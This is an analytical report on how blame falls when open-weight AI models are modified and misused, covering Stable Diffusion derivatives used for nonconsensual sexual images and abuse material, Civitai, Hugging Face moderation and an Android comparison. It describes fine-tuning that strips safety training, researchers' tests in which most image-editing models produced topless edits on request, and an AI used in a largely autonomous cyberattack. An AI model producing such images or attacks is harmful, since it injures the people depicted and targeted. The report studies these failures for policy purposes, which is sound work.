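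Actual harm may also start to influence whom politicians blame. The November report describes a series of breaches at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The chairmen treat this as a warning about Chinese models. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI in a largely autonomous attack, and the House committee's account of that case emphasizes the hackers. The developers' nationalities might explain the difference, but so might the care Anthropic showed by investigating the attack and making it public. DeepSeek can't monitor copies of its model that other people run.

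Political blame of this kind is a poor reason for Northlake to spend money on tamper resistance. If Northlake is a famous American company, politicians may criticise it after an incident whether or not its safeguards were hard to remove. If it is Chinese, they may criticise it for its nationality, which better safeguards won't change. The safeguards could still pay for themselves by preventing incidents, but Northlake would get little credit for trying.

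The chairmen also recommend that the government evaluate Chinese models systematically, which could change this. If the tests measured how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, and if politicians were willing to let a Chinese model pass and stay in the American market, a company such as Alibaba would have a strong commercial reason to make its safeguards hard to remove.

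## Where did blame fall for sexual images made with Stable Diffusion derivatives?

The politicians in those cases mostly wrote letters and reports. Payment companies have more direct power because they can stop handling a website's money. In 2025 they used it against Civitai, the main site for sharing modified versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. People had been using those versions to make sexual images of women without their consent, and sometimes of children. Critics also blamed Stability AI, the London company that released Stable Diffusion, but payment companies seem to have taken no action against it.

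### Teaching a model one face

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. During training, it learns to remove random visual noise that has been added to captioned images. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until the image fits the description. It can draw a lighthouse or a very famous actor because its training images included plenty of each, but not a particular schoolteacher whose photographs were never among them.

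An adapter, a small file of extra weights, can fill this kind of gap. The most common kind is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Its maker trains it on pictures of a single subject, such as a cartoon character, a watercolour style or a real person. An illustrator can use one to keep a character looking the same from page to page. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found adapters whose makers said they had used as few as 20 photographs of the person depicted, which is fewer than many people have posted on social media.

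People can also combine adapters, which Civitai made easy (Gorwa and Veale, 2024, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*). One person might publish an adapter that depicts an actress in ordinary clothes, and a stranger might publish another for general nudity. If a third person uses both to make nude images of her, both makers can truthfully say they never published anything sexual about a real person.

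### From the training data to the app

Several organisations helped to make Stable Diffusion. LAION, a non-profit, compiled a dataset of more than five billion links to images on the web. Stability AI funded that work, according to a news article archived by the AI Incident Database. According to another article in the database, the New York company Runway created version 1.5, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. People could therefore blame at least two companies as the original developer of version 1.5.

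Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes its safeguards as a licence, some testing with early users and a filter that blocked explicit images. The filter was a separate piece of software, so anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off. The training data contained a lot of pornography, and the model could produce explicit images without any fine-tuning.

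Civitai opened a few months later. Its users share adapters and complete models, and can also generate pictures on the site, paying with its own currency, Buzz. Other developers have used Stable Diffusion derivatives in "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Customers need no technical skill and may never have heard of Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic sexual images in September 2023. The analysis does not show how many of the 34 relied on Stable Diffusion.

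The maker of an image model derived from Stability AI's work can name its base model correctly without mentioning Stability AI. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, collected 23,947 image models whose makers had advertised them for uses that model hubs prohibit or restrict. About 92% had a base model listed, far more than is usual on Hugging Face. Illustrious was the most common, listed for 7,917 models, and Pony was listed for another 4,779. Other people built both from SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023, but the hubs list them as base models in their own right.

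### How much harm involved derivatives?

In September 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed from the internet, studied a dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law (*How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*, 2023). The forum members' conversations are good evidence of how they make these images, though a forum devoted to abuse material can't show how common the images are elsewhere. Members overwhelmingly recommended one open-source program, whose name the IWF removed from the public version of its report. Much of the most realistic material came from models fine-tuned for the purpose.

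Thorn, an American child-safety non-profit, reported in a case study published by the Partnership on AI (2024) that the most popular tools in these communities were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained on explicit images of adults. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, likewise identify modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making abuse images. The number of AI-generated abuse images and videos has kept growing. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. These figures cover every kind of AI model, so the share made with Stable Diffusion is unknown.

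Most of the evidence on images of adults comes from Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models there tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. The tag was applied loosely, since at least one of the "celebrities" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also checked a separate sample by hand and identified 2,083 models that depicted real people, 96% of whom were women.

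Someone who downloaded a celebrity model did not necessarily use it to make sexual images. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited explicit pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what their models were for. The site's bounties, which are rewards for making something on request, show a similar pattern. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counts 31 requests for deepfakes of men and 289 for deepfakes of women, of which all but 23 counted as safe for work. Some of the people who made these requests may have wanted innocent fan art, and others may have planned to add the nudity themselves.

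Wang and colleagues ran a test that helps divide responsibility between Stable Diffusion and the people who modified it. They gave harmful prompts to 170 of the derivatives they had collected and to 18 base models, then had another AI model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07, while the derivatives averaged 3.42 on the kind of content they were designed for, or 3.49 when the prompt included the words that activate them.

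By this measure, the base models could already do most of what the derivatives did. A chatbot developer can point out that a fine-tuner removed its safety training, but there was much less to remove from Stability AI's models. The comparison probably understates what adapters contribute, because standard test prompts can't measure how well an adapter depicts the one private person it was made to depict.

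### Stability AI's treatment

*AI-generated child sexual abuse images could flood the Internet* (2023), an Associated Press story carried by The Star, covered the IWF's 2023 study and gave Stable Diffusion as its example of the tools involved. The IWF, however, called the debate over releasing open-source models complex, with risks and benefits on both sides, and said it was too simple to condemn the companies responsible.

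Stability AI faced more direct criticism that December, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION's dataset, parts of which Stability AI and its partners had used for training. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. 404 Media (2024), a technology news site, put the number of suspected images at more than 3,000, of which outside organisations had confirmed about a third. Thiel told the Associated Press that companies had "effectively rushed to market" many generative AI projects, and the AP story, carried by Fortune (2023), named Stability AI as a prominent user of the dataset. According to a Forbes article in the AI Incident Database, Thiel's report also called for withdrawing models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked proper safeguards.

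This criticism reached the original developer because it was about the images Stable Diffusion learned from, which no fine-tuner had chosen. Cohere's complaint about Qwen likewise concerned behaviour that seemed to be in the original weights. Blame may reach an original developer more easily when the fault is in the model it published than when somebody else has added it.

LAION took its dataset down immediately and released a cleaned version eight months later. The model stayed up until August 2024, when Runway withdrew version 1.5, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The withdrawal can't have achieved much, because Hawkins and colleagues found a few months later that version 1.5 still had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face, presumably from copies that other accounts had posted.

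Stability AI had made a more substantial change long before the Stanford report. In November 2022 it released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on images filtered to remove adult content. The IWF quotes Stability AI's chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, as saying that certain images "could cause legal troubles for all involved and destroy all this". He sounds more worried about prosecution than about bad press.

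Filtering pornography out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that a user can't just switch off, because a model trained on very little of it has to learn it from scratch. Kamachee and colleagues counted the derivatives on Civitai that were tagged as explicit.

| Base model | Explicit derivatives | Explicit derivatives for each non-explicit one |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 |
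| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Explicit derivatives fell from 37,075 for version 1 to 186 for version 2, mostly because few people built anything on version 2, which many users disliked. The last column implies that version 2 had only about 930 non-explicit derivatives, compared with roughly 76,000 for version 1. The explicit share of derivatives also roughly halved, from about 33% to 17%. This is better evidence that the filter itself worked than the drop in numbers, though the two versions also differed in other ways.

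Kamachee and colleagues infer from the figures for SDXL that Stability AI went back to training on explicit images after users complained. But the IWF, writing three months after SDXL came out, said the company had excluded such images since version 2.0, and Stability AI's technical report on SDXL doesn't settle the question. If Kamachee and colleagues are right, the company was losing users and so gave up a safeguard that survived modification. It would have done so a month after *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, warned that people were using open-source image models to make abuse material. In the earlier calculation, d, the value of lost adoption, would have been larger than anything Stability AI expected to save in blame.

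### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai started with almost no rules. Gorwa and Veale describe staff telling users in early 2023 that they had copied standard terms of service and that none of them were lawyers. The company published fuller rules in mid-2023 and raised about $5 million in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The rules banned sexual pictures of real people but not the models that could make them. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole, because people could upload such models as long as the sample pictures weren't sexual.

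404 Media reported that executives at OctoML, which generated the pictures people ordered on Civitai's site, had said some of the pictures "could be categorized as child pornography". The coverage led Civitai and OctoML to introduce new safeguards, but the market in models of real people continued.

Payment companies achieved much more. In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content and stopped people earning money from depictions of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor, and from 23 May users could no longer pay by card for Buzz or new memberships, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Its *Policy Update* (2025) calls this "a requirement to continue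 conversations with specialist payment partners" and says that the company had to finish it that week.

Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so pressure from payment companies may not have been the only reason for its restrictions. But those companies set the deadline, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the same pressure led a rival site, Tensor.Art, to restrict the same kinds of content.

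Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models under the ban, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which draws on research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. Wagner and Cetinic had gathered records of 231,252 models and 40.6 million images from the site for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). The ban was indiscriminate. The deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have wanted for satire. A payment company has little reason to protect satire if it can avoid a scandal by banning everything.

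The ban also came too late to remove the models from circulation. Users had already saved many of them, and reuploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. Something similar had happened after the April rules. Wang and colleagues found that the next day CivArchive, a site with no published content policy, added a large share of the harmful-purpose models in their data for that month. The number of new harmful-purpose models on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

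Payment companies could put pressure on Civitai because they processed every card sale of its Buzz and memberships. They also had reputations to protect, and a reporter could embarrass them by pointing to the transactions. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* had accused Stripe, one of the largest processors, of making money from AI sites that produced non-consensual sexual images while refusing to serve the adult industry.

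Stability AI earns nothing when someone downloads an old version of Stable Diffusion and uses it at home. A payment processor could have threatened the company's other business, such as its paid image service, but that would have punished Stability AI for images that neither company had earned anything from. Developers that give away their weights receive no revenue from derivatives, so outsiders can't put pressure on them by threatening to cut it off.

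### App operators and users

People who ran nudify apps or used image models to make criminal material faced lawsuits or criminal charges. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of sixteen nudify websites, but not the developers of the image models behind them. Three months earlier, US prosecutors had charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children, treating the model as his tool. According to Kamachee and colleagues, police made dozens of arrests in early 2025 connected with an online group of hundreds of people dedicated to AI-generated abuse material.

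Makers of derivatives have mostly escaped blame, partly because the law did not cover them. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation noted that even a model fine-tuned on abuse images was legal in Britain. In February 2025 the British government introduced an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI image generator for child sexual abuse. "Adapting" most naturally describes fine-tuning. The offence would probably not cover a company that publishes a general-purpose model, unless it had designed the model for abuse.

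### Later models and the EU ban

There is little sign that blame for Stable Diffusion led other developers to release later models with better safeguards. Black Forest Labs released its open image model, Flux, in August 2024, eight months after the Stanford report. Hawkins and colleagues found that 29% of 4,358 Flux derivatives depicted real people, compared with 7% of 10,991 Stable Diffusion derivatives. By that December, real people were the subject of 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai. Flux was popular partly because it drew faces better and was easy to adapt, but evidently neither its training nor its licence did much to discourage people from using it to depict real people.

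The same thing is now happening with video. Kamachee and colleagues studied ten popular families of open-weight video models and found that Alibaba's Wan dominated explicit content. In their searches of Civitai and an archive site, Wan accounted for 62% of the explicit models and 41% of the others. Its shares of explicit and other videos on Civitai were much closer, at 94% and 91%, so Wan may simply be the model that most people use for everything.

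Alibaba's technical report on Wan has one sentence on filtering out inappropriate images. None of the ten developers reported testing what their model would do after someone had fine-tuned it on explicit material. The researchers asked all ten for comment, and only the developer of CogVideoX replied, briefly. Developers who expected to be blamed for deepfakes would probably have had an answer ready. The congressional letters about Alibaba's models were about the Chinese state and did not mention deepfakes.

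Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who publish capable video models without filtering the data or adding safeguards foreseeably contribute to the harm. One of the authors is Biderman of EleutherAI, which published GPT-J without any safety training in 2021. Expert opinion about what original developers owe the public may be changing, though the consequences for them have changed little.

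A developer that also runs the app is much easier to blame. In late December 2025 people used the image-editing feature of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Grok's image model was not open-weight. xAI had trained it, offered it to the public and decided what it would refuse, so there was no fine-tuner or model hub to share the blame.

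An EU ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced that month. The ban is part of the AI Act, whose prohibitions bind those who put an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or use it professionally. The obvious target is the operator of a nudify app, even if it is based outside the EU. The Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who uses it at home to "undress" a classmate in a photograph would fall under national criminal law instead.

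How the ban applies to a company such as Black Forest Labs is less certain. The Act distinguishes between a model and a finished system, and a developer that publishes only weights supplies a model with many lawful uses. If it also offers an image generator to the public, as xAI does, it supplies a system too, and the ban is more likely to apply to it. The ban could therefore give developers a stronger reason to add safeguards to their own apps than to the weights they give away.

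## Do model hubs take on the reputation that developers shed?

Suppose Mara uploads Heron-Velvet to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's name is at the top of the page where people download the model, even though the company didn't train it or remove its refusals. Hugging Face can also delete that page, which Northlake can't do. If people blame the hub when derivatives do harm, the hub might take over some of the policing that Northlake has little reason to do.

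### What a hub can do

A hub can verify publishers, show which models a model was built from, rank models, restrict downloads, label risky models and remove them. Hugging Face does all of these to some extent, but it leaves most of these decisions to whoever uploads the model.

An organisation on a paid plan can get a verified badge once Hugging Face has confirmed its web domain, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*. A badge would help people avoid an impostor's copy of Heron, but it would not be evidence that Heron is safe.

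If Mara names Heron in the optional base model field, Heron-Velvet's page will show the connection, and anyone looking at Heron can find Heron-Velvet in a list of its derivatives. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the site works out whether a derivative is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. The site stores both models' weights, so it could compare them when Mara leaves the field blank, but the documentation mentions no such check.

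Mara can also add a "not-for-all-audiences" tag, which shows a warning that visitors click through. According to Hugging Face's guide to restricted models, she can require people to share their username and email address before they download the model. This setting is off by default, and if she turns it on, approval is automatic unless she chooses otherwise.

Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI to check models for malicious code, and shows users the results before they download anything, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. These checks protect the person downloading the model, but not a woman whose photograph that person plans to alter and who may never have visited the site.

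Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) make uploaders solely responsible for what they post and allow the company to remove it at its discretion. Its content policy bans sexual content made without consent, any sexual content involving minors, and content designed to break into computer systems. But in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it preferred to let users and uploaders settle their conflicts, "intervening only when necessary".

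Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion. That is sensible for a broken file, but someone who finds a model of herself may not want to draw attention to it. The company also accepts reports by email.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Gorwa and Veale, who compared how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai moderate models, argue that a model is harder to judge than a picture because it is both content and a tool. It may have memorised illegal or private material from its training data, which nobody can see by looking at the weights. It can also produce new outputs, and the harm depends on who is using it. A model that imitates hate speech could help a researcher detect it or help a troll post it. When GPT-4chan arrived in 2022, Hugging Face had no content policy that covered such a case.

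GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* lists the context its staff may consider, including how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which websites it links to and what help its maintainers give. Two people could therefore upload the same face-swapping program, and GitHub might remove only the copy whose instructions explain how to make fake nude images of a classmate.

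This is reasonable, but it gives uploaders a reason to write blander descriptions. Hugging Face's rule against content "designed" for hacking has the same weakness. In October 2026 the company removed a model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same account still offered similar models described only as unrestricted, and that other accounts still advertised models for offensive hacking. The company didn't explain why it had removed one and left the others. Models without refusals can have legitimate uses, so removing all such models would be a much bigger decision than removing one with an incriminating name.

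Moderators who rely on judgement can also be inconsistent. While Joe Biden was president, Hugging Face removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left up similar models of Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A company co-founder said the terms of the underlying software forbade political uses and Hugging Face's own terms forbade impersonation without consent. Both reasons seem to apply to Biden too. Some people suspected a political motive because China had recently blocked the site, but the company may have acted only on the models that someone had reported.

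### The models that Civitai banned

In 2025, Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, and users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. According to 404 Media, a group of hundreds of people on the chat service Discord organised the move. Some shared a program, also hosted on Hugging Face, that transferred models in batches.

The archivists gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so visitors to the page couldn't tell whom a model depicted, and searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find it. Instead, people used a separate website where they could enter the model's old name, its old address or its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, to get sample pictures and a link to the copy on Hugging Face. Hugging Face stored the files for free, while the other site provided the labels and search that would have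 revealed what they were.

The 404 Media reporter found the copies by entering a list of deleted models into the archivists' website. The list came from the researchers Wagner and Cetinic and included the models' hashes. Hugging Face could have checked its own files against those hashes, although an uploader can defeat this check by changing the file slightly. The company didn't answer the reporter's questions. Its policy banned sexual content made without the consent of the person shown, but it didn't ban models of real people, and many of these models could make either innocent or sexual pictures.

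Some cases were much clearer. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that Hugging Face hosted dozens of models with explicit names, including one, on the site for almost five months, for making sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress. A spokesperson replied that the team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and invited the journalists to report any they knew of. Transformer sent a list of links, and Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others up and didn't ban the most prolific uploaders.

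### AI Forensics' tests

Hugging Face also hosts more than a million "Spaces", apps that people can use in a web browser without downloading a model or knowing how to run one. The company has much more control over Spaces than over downloaded models, because a Space runs on its service and stops working if the company shuts it down.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested these apps in three ways. First, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% appeared to check their outputs for explicit content, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

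They then identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that ranked highest by default on Hugging Face. They gave nine models an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked each, in six plain words, for a topless version. Seven complied. The researchers used no tricks to get around safeguards, so the seven had either no safeguards or very weak ones. A visitor who followed the site's default ranking would have found such a tool almost immediately.

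Finally, they set up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They didn't advertise them as sexual. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% asked to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the picture, and 6.7% (about 53) concerned a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a minimum because other apps openly advertise sexual uses, but that seems too confident. Users who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and the researchers deliberately recorded nothing that would let them count individual people. Free apps without filters may also attract people whom other services have refused, while someone who wants to remove a background can use almost any photo editor. But even if the true share were half as large, the hub would have a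 serious problem.

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards for image-editing tools, and said it couldn't filter every prompt or scan every output across the platform. WIRED reported both replies, according to a letter that the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published two days later. The company may be right that it can't filter everything, because each app runs code that its creator wrote. A week later, however, AI Forensics announced a program that tests whether an app hosted on Hugging Face can produce fake nudes, and had used it to find offending apps automatically (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). The hub could run a similar test on each popular app without reading anyone's prompts.

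Public criticism focused on Hugging Face, although the researchers said they were only asking it to moderate the tools better, not accusing it of being their source. In her letter to Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, Senator Maggie Hassan asked what Hugging Face, the app's operator, the model's developer and any outside service provider each do to prevent misuse, but the other items in her long list all concerned Hugging Face's own conduct. The developers of the seven models received much less attention, even though the models had needed no special prompting.

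### Who can punish a hub?

Regulators have had the clearest effect. In November 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings that Australians were using models from the site to make child sexual exploitation material, including images of real children. Account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk that a model they upload could produce such material or pro-terrorist material. Hugging Face must act if it learns that someone has broken this rule, or eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

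The regulator called hubs "gatekeepers" and compared them to app stores. This was a significant change from 2024, when Gorwa and Veale described hubs as falling between the laws on social media and AI. But the new duty doesn't cover fake nudes of adults, and it depends on Hugging Face discovering the breach. Changing the terms had not been enough to get filters into most of the site's apps by the time AI Forensics tested them, about seven months after the announcement.

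France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, responded to the tests by referring Hugging Face to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). Senator Hassan could demand answers but could not impose a fine.

Reporters can embarrass the company into removing the models they ask about, but this is a slow way to moderate a site with 3 million models. Transformer's experience suggests that it doesn't always work even for the models a reporter asks about.

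Business customers provide money that people like Mara don't, which might give them more power over Hugging Face, but they can protect themselves without asking it to clean up the public site. The main business plan starts at $50 a month per member, according to Boudier in *Hugging Face Enterprise*, so a company with 1,000 members would pay about $600,000 a year. The top plan lets a company choose which public models and apps its employees can reach. Boudier also describes a new product, still in preview, that enforces a company's rules on licences and scans models before employees can use them. A bank might even pay more for this protection because the public site is disorderly.

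Payment companies forced Civitai to act, but they don't seem to have put similar pressure on Hugging Face. Hugging Face mostly sells subscriptions and computing power, and its business customers include Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce. A payment company would lose respectable business by dropping it, and would find it harder to show that any particular payment was for something harmful.

### What a hub loses by removing models

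Moderation costs money, though perhaps less than one might expect for such a large site. Having a person spend ten minutes on each of 3 million models would take about 500,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 280 people. Automated tests would be much cheaper, and the hub could start with the most popular models.

Mistakenly removing harmless models might hurt Hugging Face more. If it used a test that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless models, it could remove nearly 30,000 of them, and their makers would have good reason to move elsewhere. Hugging Face attracts paying customers partly because it has almost every open model, including strange ones that few people want. Some users also object to removals on principle. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, one complained that "a model is a tool".

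Stricter platforms don't always do much better. Apple and Google review apps before listing them, but 109 of the 155 face-swapping apps that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested could make fake nudes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Another 16 refused only some of the attempts. Hugging Face would probably need to test what an app can do, rather than approve it based on its description.

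### Nvidia's purchase

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, in a deal due to close in 2027. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises the site will remain open to every model developer and nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips to build on it. He also says Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation, but doesn't explain what this would mean for moderation.

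Nvidia is much better known than Hugging Face, and in the political cases better-known companies attracted more blame. After the sale, a senator angry about deepfakes could summon Jensen Huang instead of Delangue. Nvidia could also easily afford to test popular models and apps. But the hub would be a small part of its business, and Nvidia profits when people run more models, which gives it some reason to leave borderline ones alone.

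Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models, so it would be ranking and policing its rivals' models alongside its own. If it introduced a safety score and its own models did well, Alibaba might reasonably suspect that the test was biased. Politicians who want fewer Chinese models in American products might also press Nvidia to rank them lower or remove them, despite Huang's promises. A safety score would be more believable if an independent organisation ran the test and published its methods.

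### Would stricter hubs make base models safer?

A hub can make a harmful model harder to get by removing it, even if copies exist elsewhere. The 404 Media reporter found roughly a tenth of Civitai's deleted models on Hugging Face. Others were surely available elsewhere, but people had to know about a separate website to find the copies on Hugging Face. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a determined criminal can strip out a model's safeguards himself, but that offering a model without refusals to everyone is different. Removal probably stops some casual users but few determined ones.

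None of this gives Northlake a reason to make Heron safer. If Hugging Face deletes Heron-Velvet, Mara loses her page, but Heron is as easy to modify as before. Northlake's incentive may even get weaker. A hub that quickly removes dangerous derivatives reduces the number of incidents that could embarrass Northlake, so Northlake has less to gain from a safeguard that would have prevented them. A hub that takes most of the public criticism also reduces Northlake's share of the blame.

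A hub could strengthen the incentive by testing the base models. It could fine-tune each one on the same small set of harmful examples, measure what share of dangerous requests it then answers, and publish the result on the model's page and use it in rankings. Suppose Heron answers 40% of the requests after this fine-tuning and a rival answers 95%. After an incident, Northlake could show customers and reporters public evidence that it had taken more care.

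The test needn't be very expensive. Stripping Llama 2 of its safety training cost less than $200. Even at $2,000 a model, testing the thousand base models with the most derivatives would cost $2 million. But people who want a model without safeguards could use the scores to find the easiest one to strip.

Hugging Face may already have a rule it could use for this. Its policy, as captured in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" against child sexual exploitation and pro-terrorist material before they upload a model. ConductAtlas labels this a duty on Australian users, but eSafety described it as applying to all account holders. On eSafety's reading, it would cover both Northlake and Mara, since both upload models. Hugging Face could decide that appropriate steps for a major developer include testing whether a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning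 would make its model produce such material. But Hugging Face would risk losing popular models to a less demanding hub, so it is unlikely to do this unless regulators apply the same rule to its competitors.

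## What does Android show about blame for modified versions of shared software?

Google risks less than a model hub does when it tests other people's products. It gives away Android, its phone software, and lets manufacturers modify it. Manufacturers must pass Google's tests to get its app store, which most of them need to sell phones. No AI developer has that much control over modified versions of its models, yet Android still appears in headlines about infected devices that Google never approved.

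### Free code and licensed apps

Android is an operating system for phones and other mobile devices. In 2005, Google bought the company that first developed it. By July 2018, Android ran on about 80% of the world's smart mobile devices, according to an estimate in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026). Google publishes the source code of each new version, and anyone can change the code and install the result, known as a fork, on a device.

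Android's free code covers a phone's basic functions but leaves out the Play Store, Gmail and Google's other apps. Manufacturers need a licence for those apps, and Google's *Check & fix Play Protect certification status* explains that only devices that pass Google's compatibility tests are eligible. Google also owns the Android trademark, which gives it some control over who can use the name to sell a product.

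A typical Samsung phone runs Samsung's modified version of Android along with Google's apps, and has passed the tests. Amazon used the free code to build Fire OS, which it sells under its own name without the Play Store. A little-known factory can put the same code in a television box without ever contacting Google. If Google plays the role of Northlake, each of these companies plays the roles of both Mara and Lull's maker, because it modifies the software and sells the finished product.

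### Late security updates

When someone finds a security flaw in Android, Google publishes a fix in a monthly bulletin. The manufacturer then adapts the fix to its phones, a mobile carrier may have to approve it, and the owner installs it. Samsung has to prepare about 20,000 variations of each update to cover its models, countries and carriers, according to *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024).

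Jones, Yen and colleagues, in *Deploying Android Security Updates*, studied four American carriers from August 2015 to December 2019. They found that manufacturers and carriers took a median of 24 days to release a security update, and owners took another 11 days to install it.

Acar and colleagues later collected 367,000 update records covering 599 devices. Google's Pixel phones received every monthly update without delay. Samsung's devices waited 140 days on average, but some extremely late ones raise that figure, and 211 of the 256 devices averaged less than 70 days. One of the researchers works at Google, whose phones did very well in the comparison, but the team published its data so that others can check it.

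Phones also stop receiving updates after a few years. Acar and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion Android devices were no longer getting security fixes in 2020.

A hacker can therefore break into a phone through a flaw that Google fixed months earlier. Some owners know that Google isn't causing the delay, and their complaints on manufacturers' forums are sometimes about a specific model or carrier. But people choosing between an iPhone and "an Android" may only have heard that Android phones get updates late. Nobody seems to have measured how many sales Google's more careful partners have lost because of this reputation.

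### BadBox

The clearest case of other companies' devices harming Android's reputation is BadBox 2.0, a network of infected television boxes, tablets and projectors. Many left the factory with malware installed, and criminals used them for advertising fraud. SecurityWeek reported that the network included over a million devices in more than 220 countries. By July 2025 the count was over 10 million, according to Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025).

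The security company HUMAN, which investigated BadBox with Google, explained that the devices ran the free code and that Google had not certified them. Tom's Guide's *Over 1 million Android devices infected with password-stealing, pre-installed botnet malware* quotes this explanation, but the headline leaves it out. In February 2026 ngCERT (2026), the Nigerian government's cybersecurity team, called BadBox "a large-scale Android malware supply chain threat" and mentioned the free code further down.

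"Android" was accurate, but writers probably chose it because most readers wouldn't recognize the name of a small factory. Coverage of the Chai death probably used "ChatGPT", inaccurately, for the same reason: readers were more likely to know the name.

Google sued the people behind BadBox and set its malware scanner to block the apps involved. It also stressed that the infected devices lacked its security protections. But Google had another reason to act, because it sells advertising and the criminals were committing advertising fraud. The headlines alone don't show that BadBox put anyone off buying a certified phone.

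People can blame the right company when investigators can identify it. In 2017 researchers traced a backdoor in several phones, including a popular model from the American brand BLU, to a Chinese software supplier called Adups. Amazon responded by dropping BLU from one of its promotions, according to *An Analysis of Pre-installed Android Software* (Gamba, Rashed and colleagues, 2019).

Gamba and colleagues found that such tracing is often impossible. They gathered the preinstalled software from 1,742 device models sold by 214 brands, only 22% of them certified Google partners. Each app had a digital certificate meant to identify its maker, but makers fill in these details themselves. The researchers found 115 certificates that named the maker only as "Android". Other certificates made it look as if companies such as Google had signed apps that they certainly hadn't, so a careless investigator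 could easily have blamed Google for somebody else's software.

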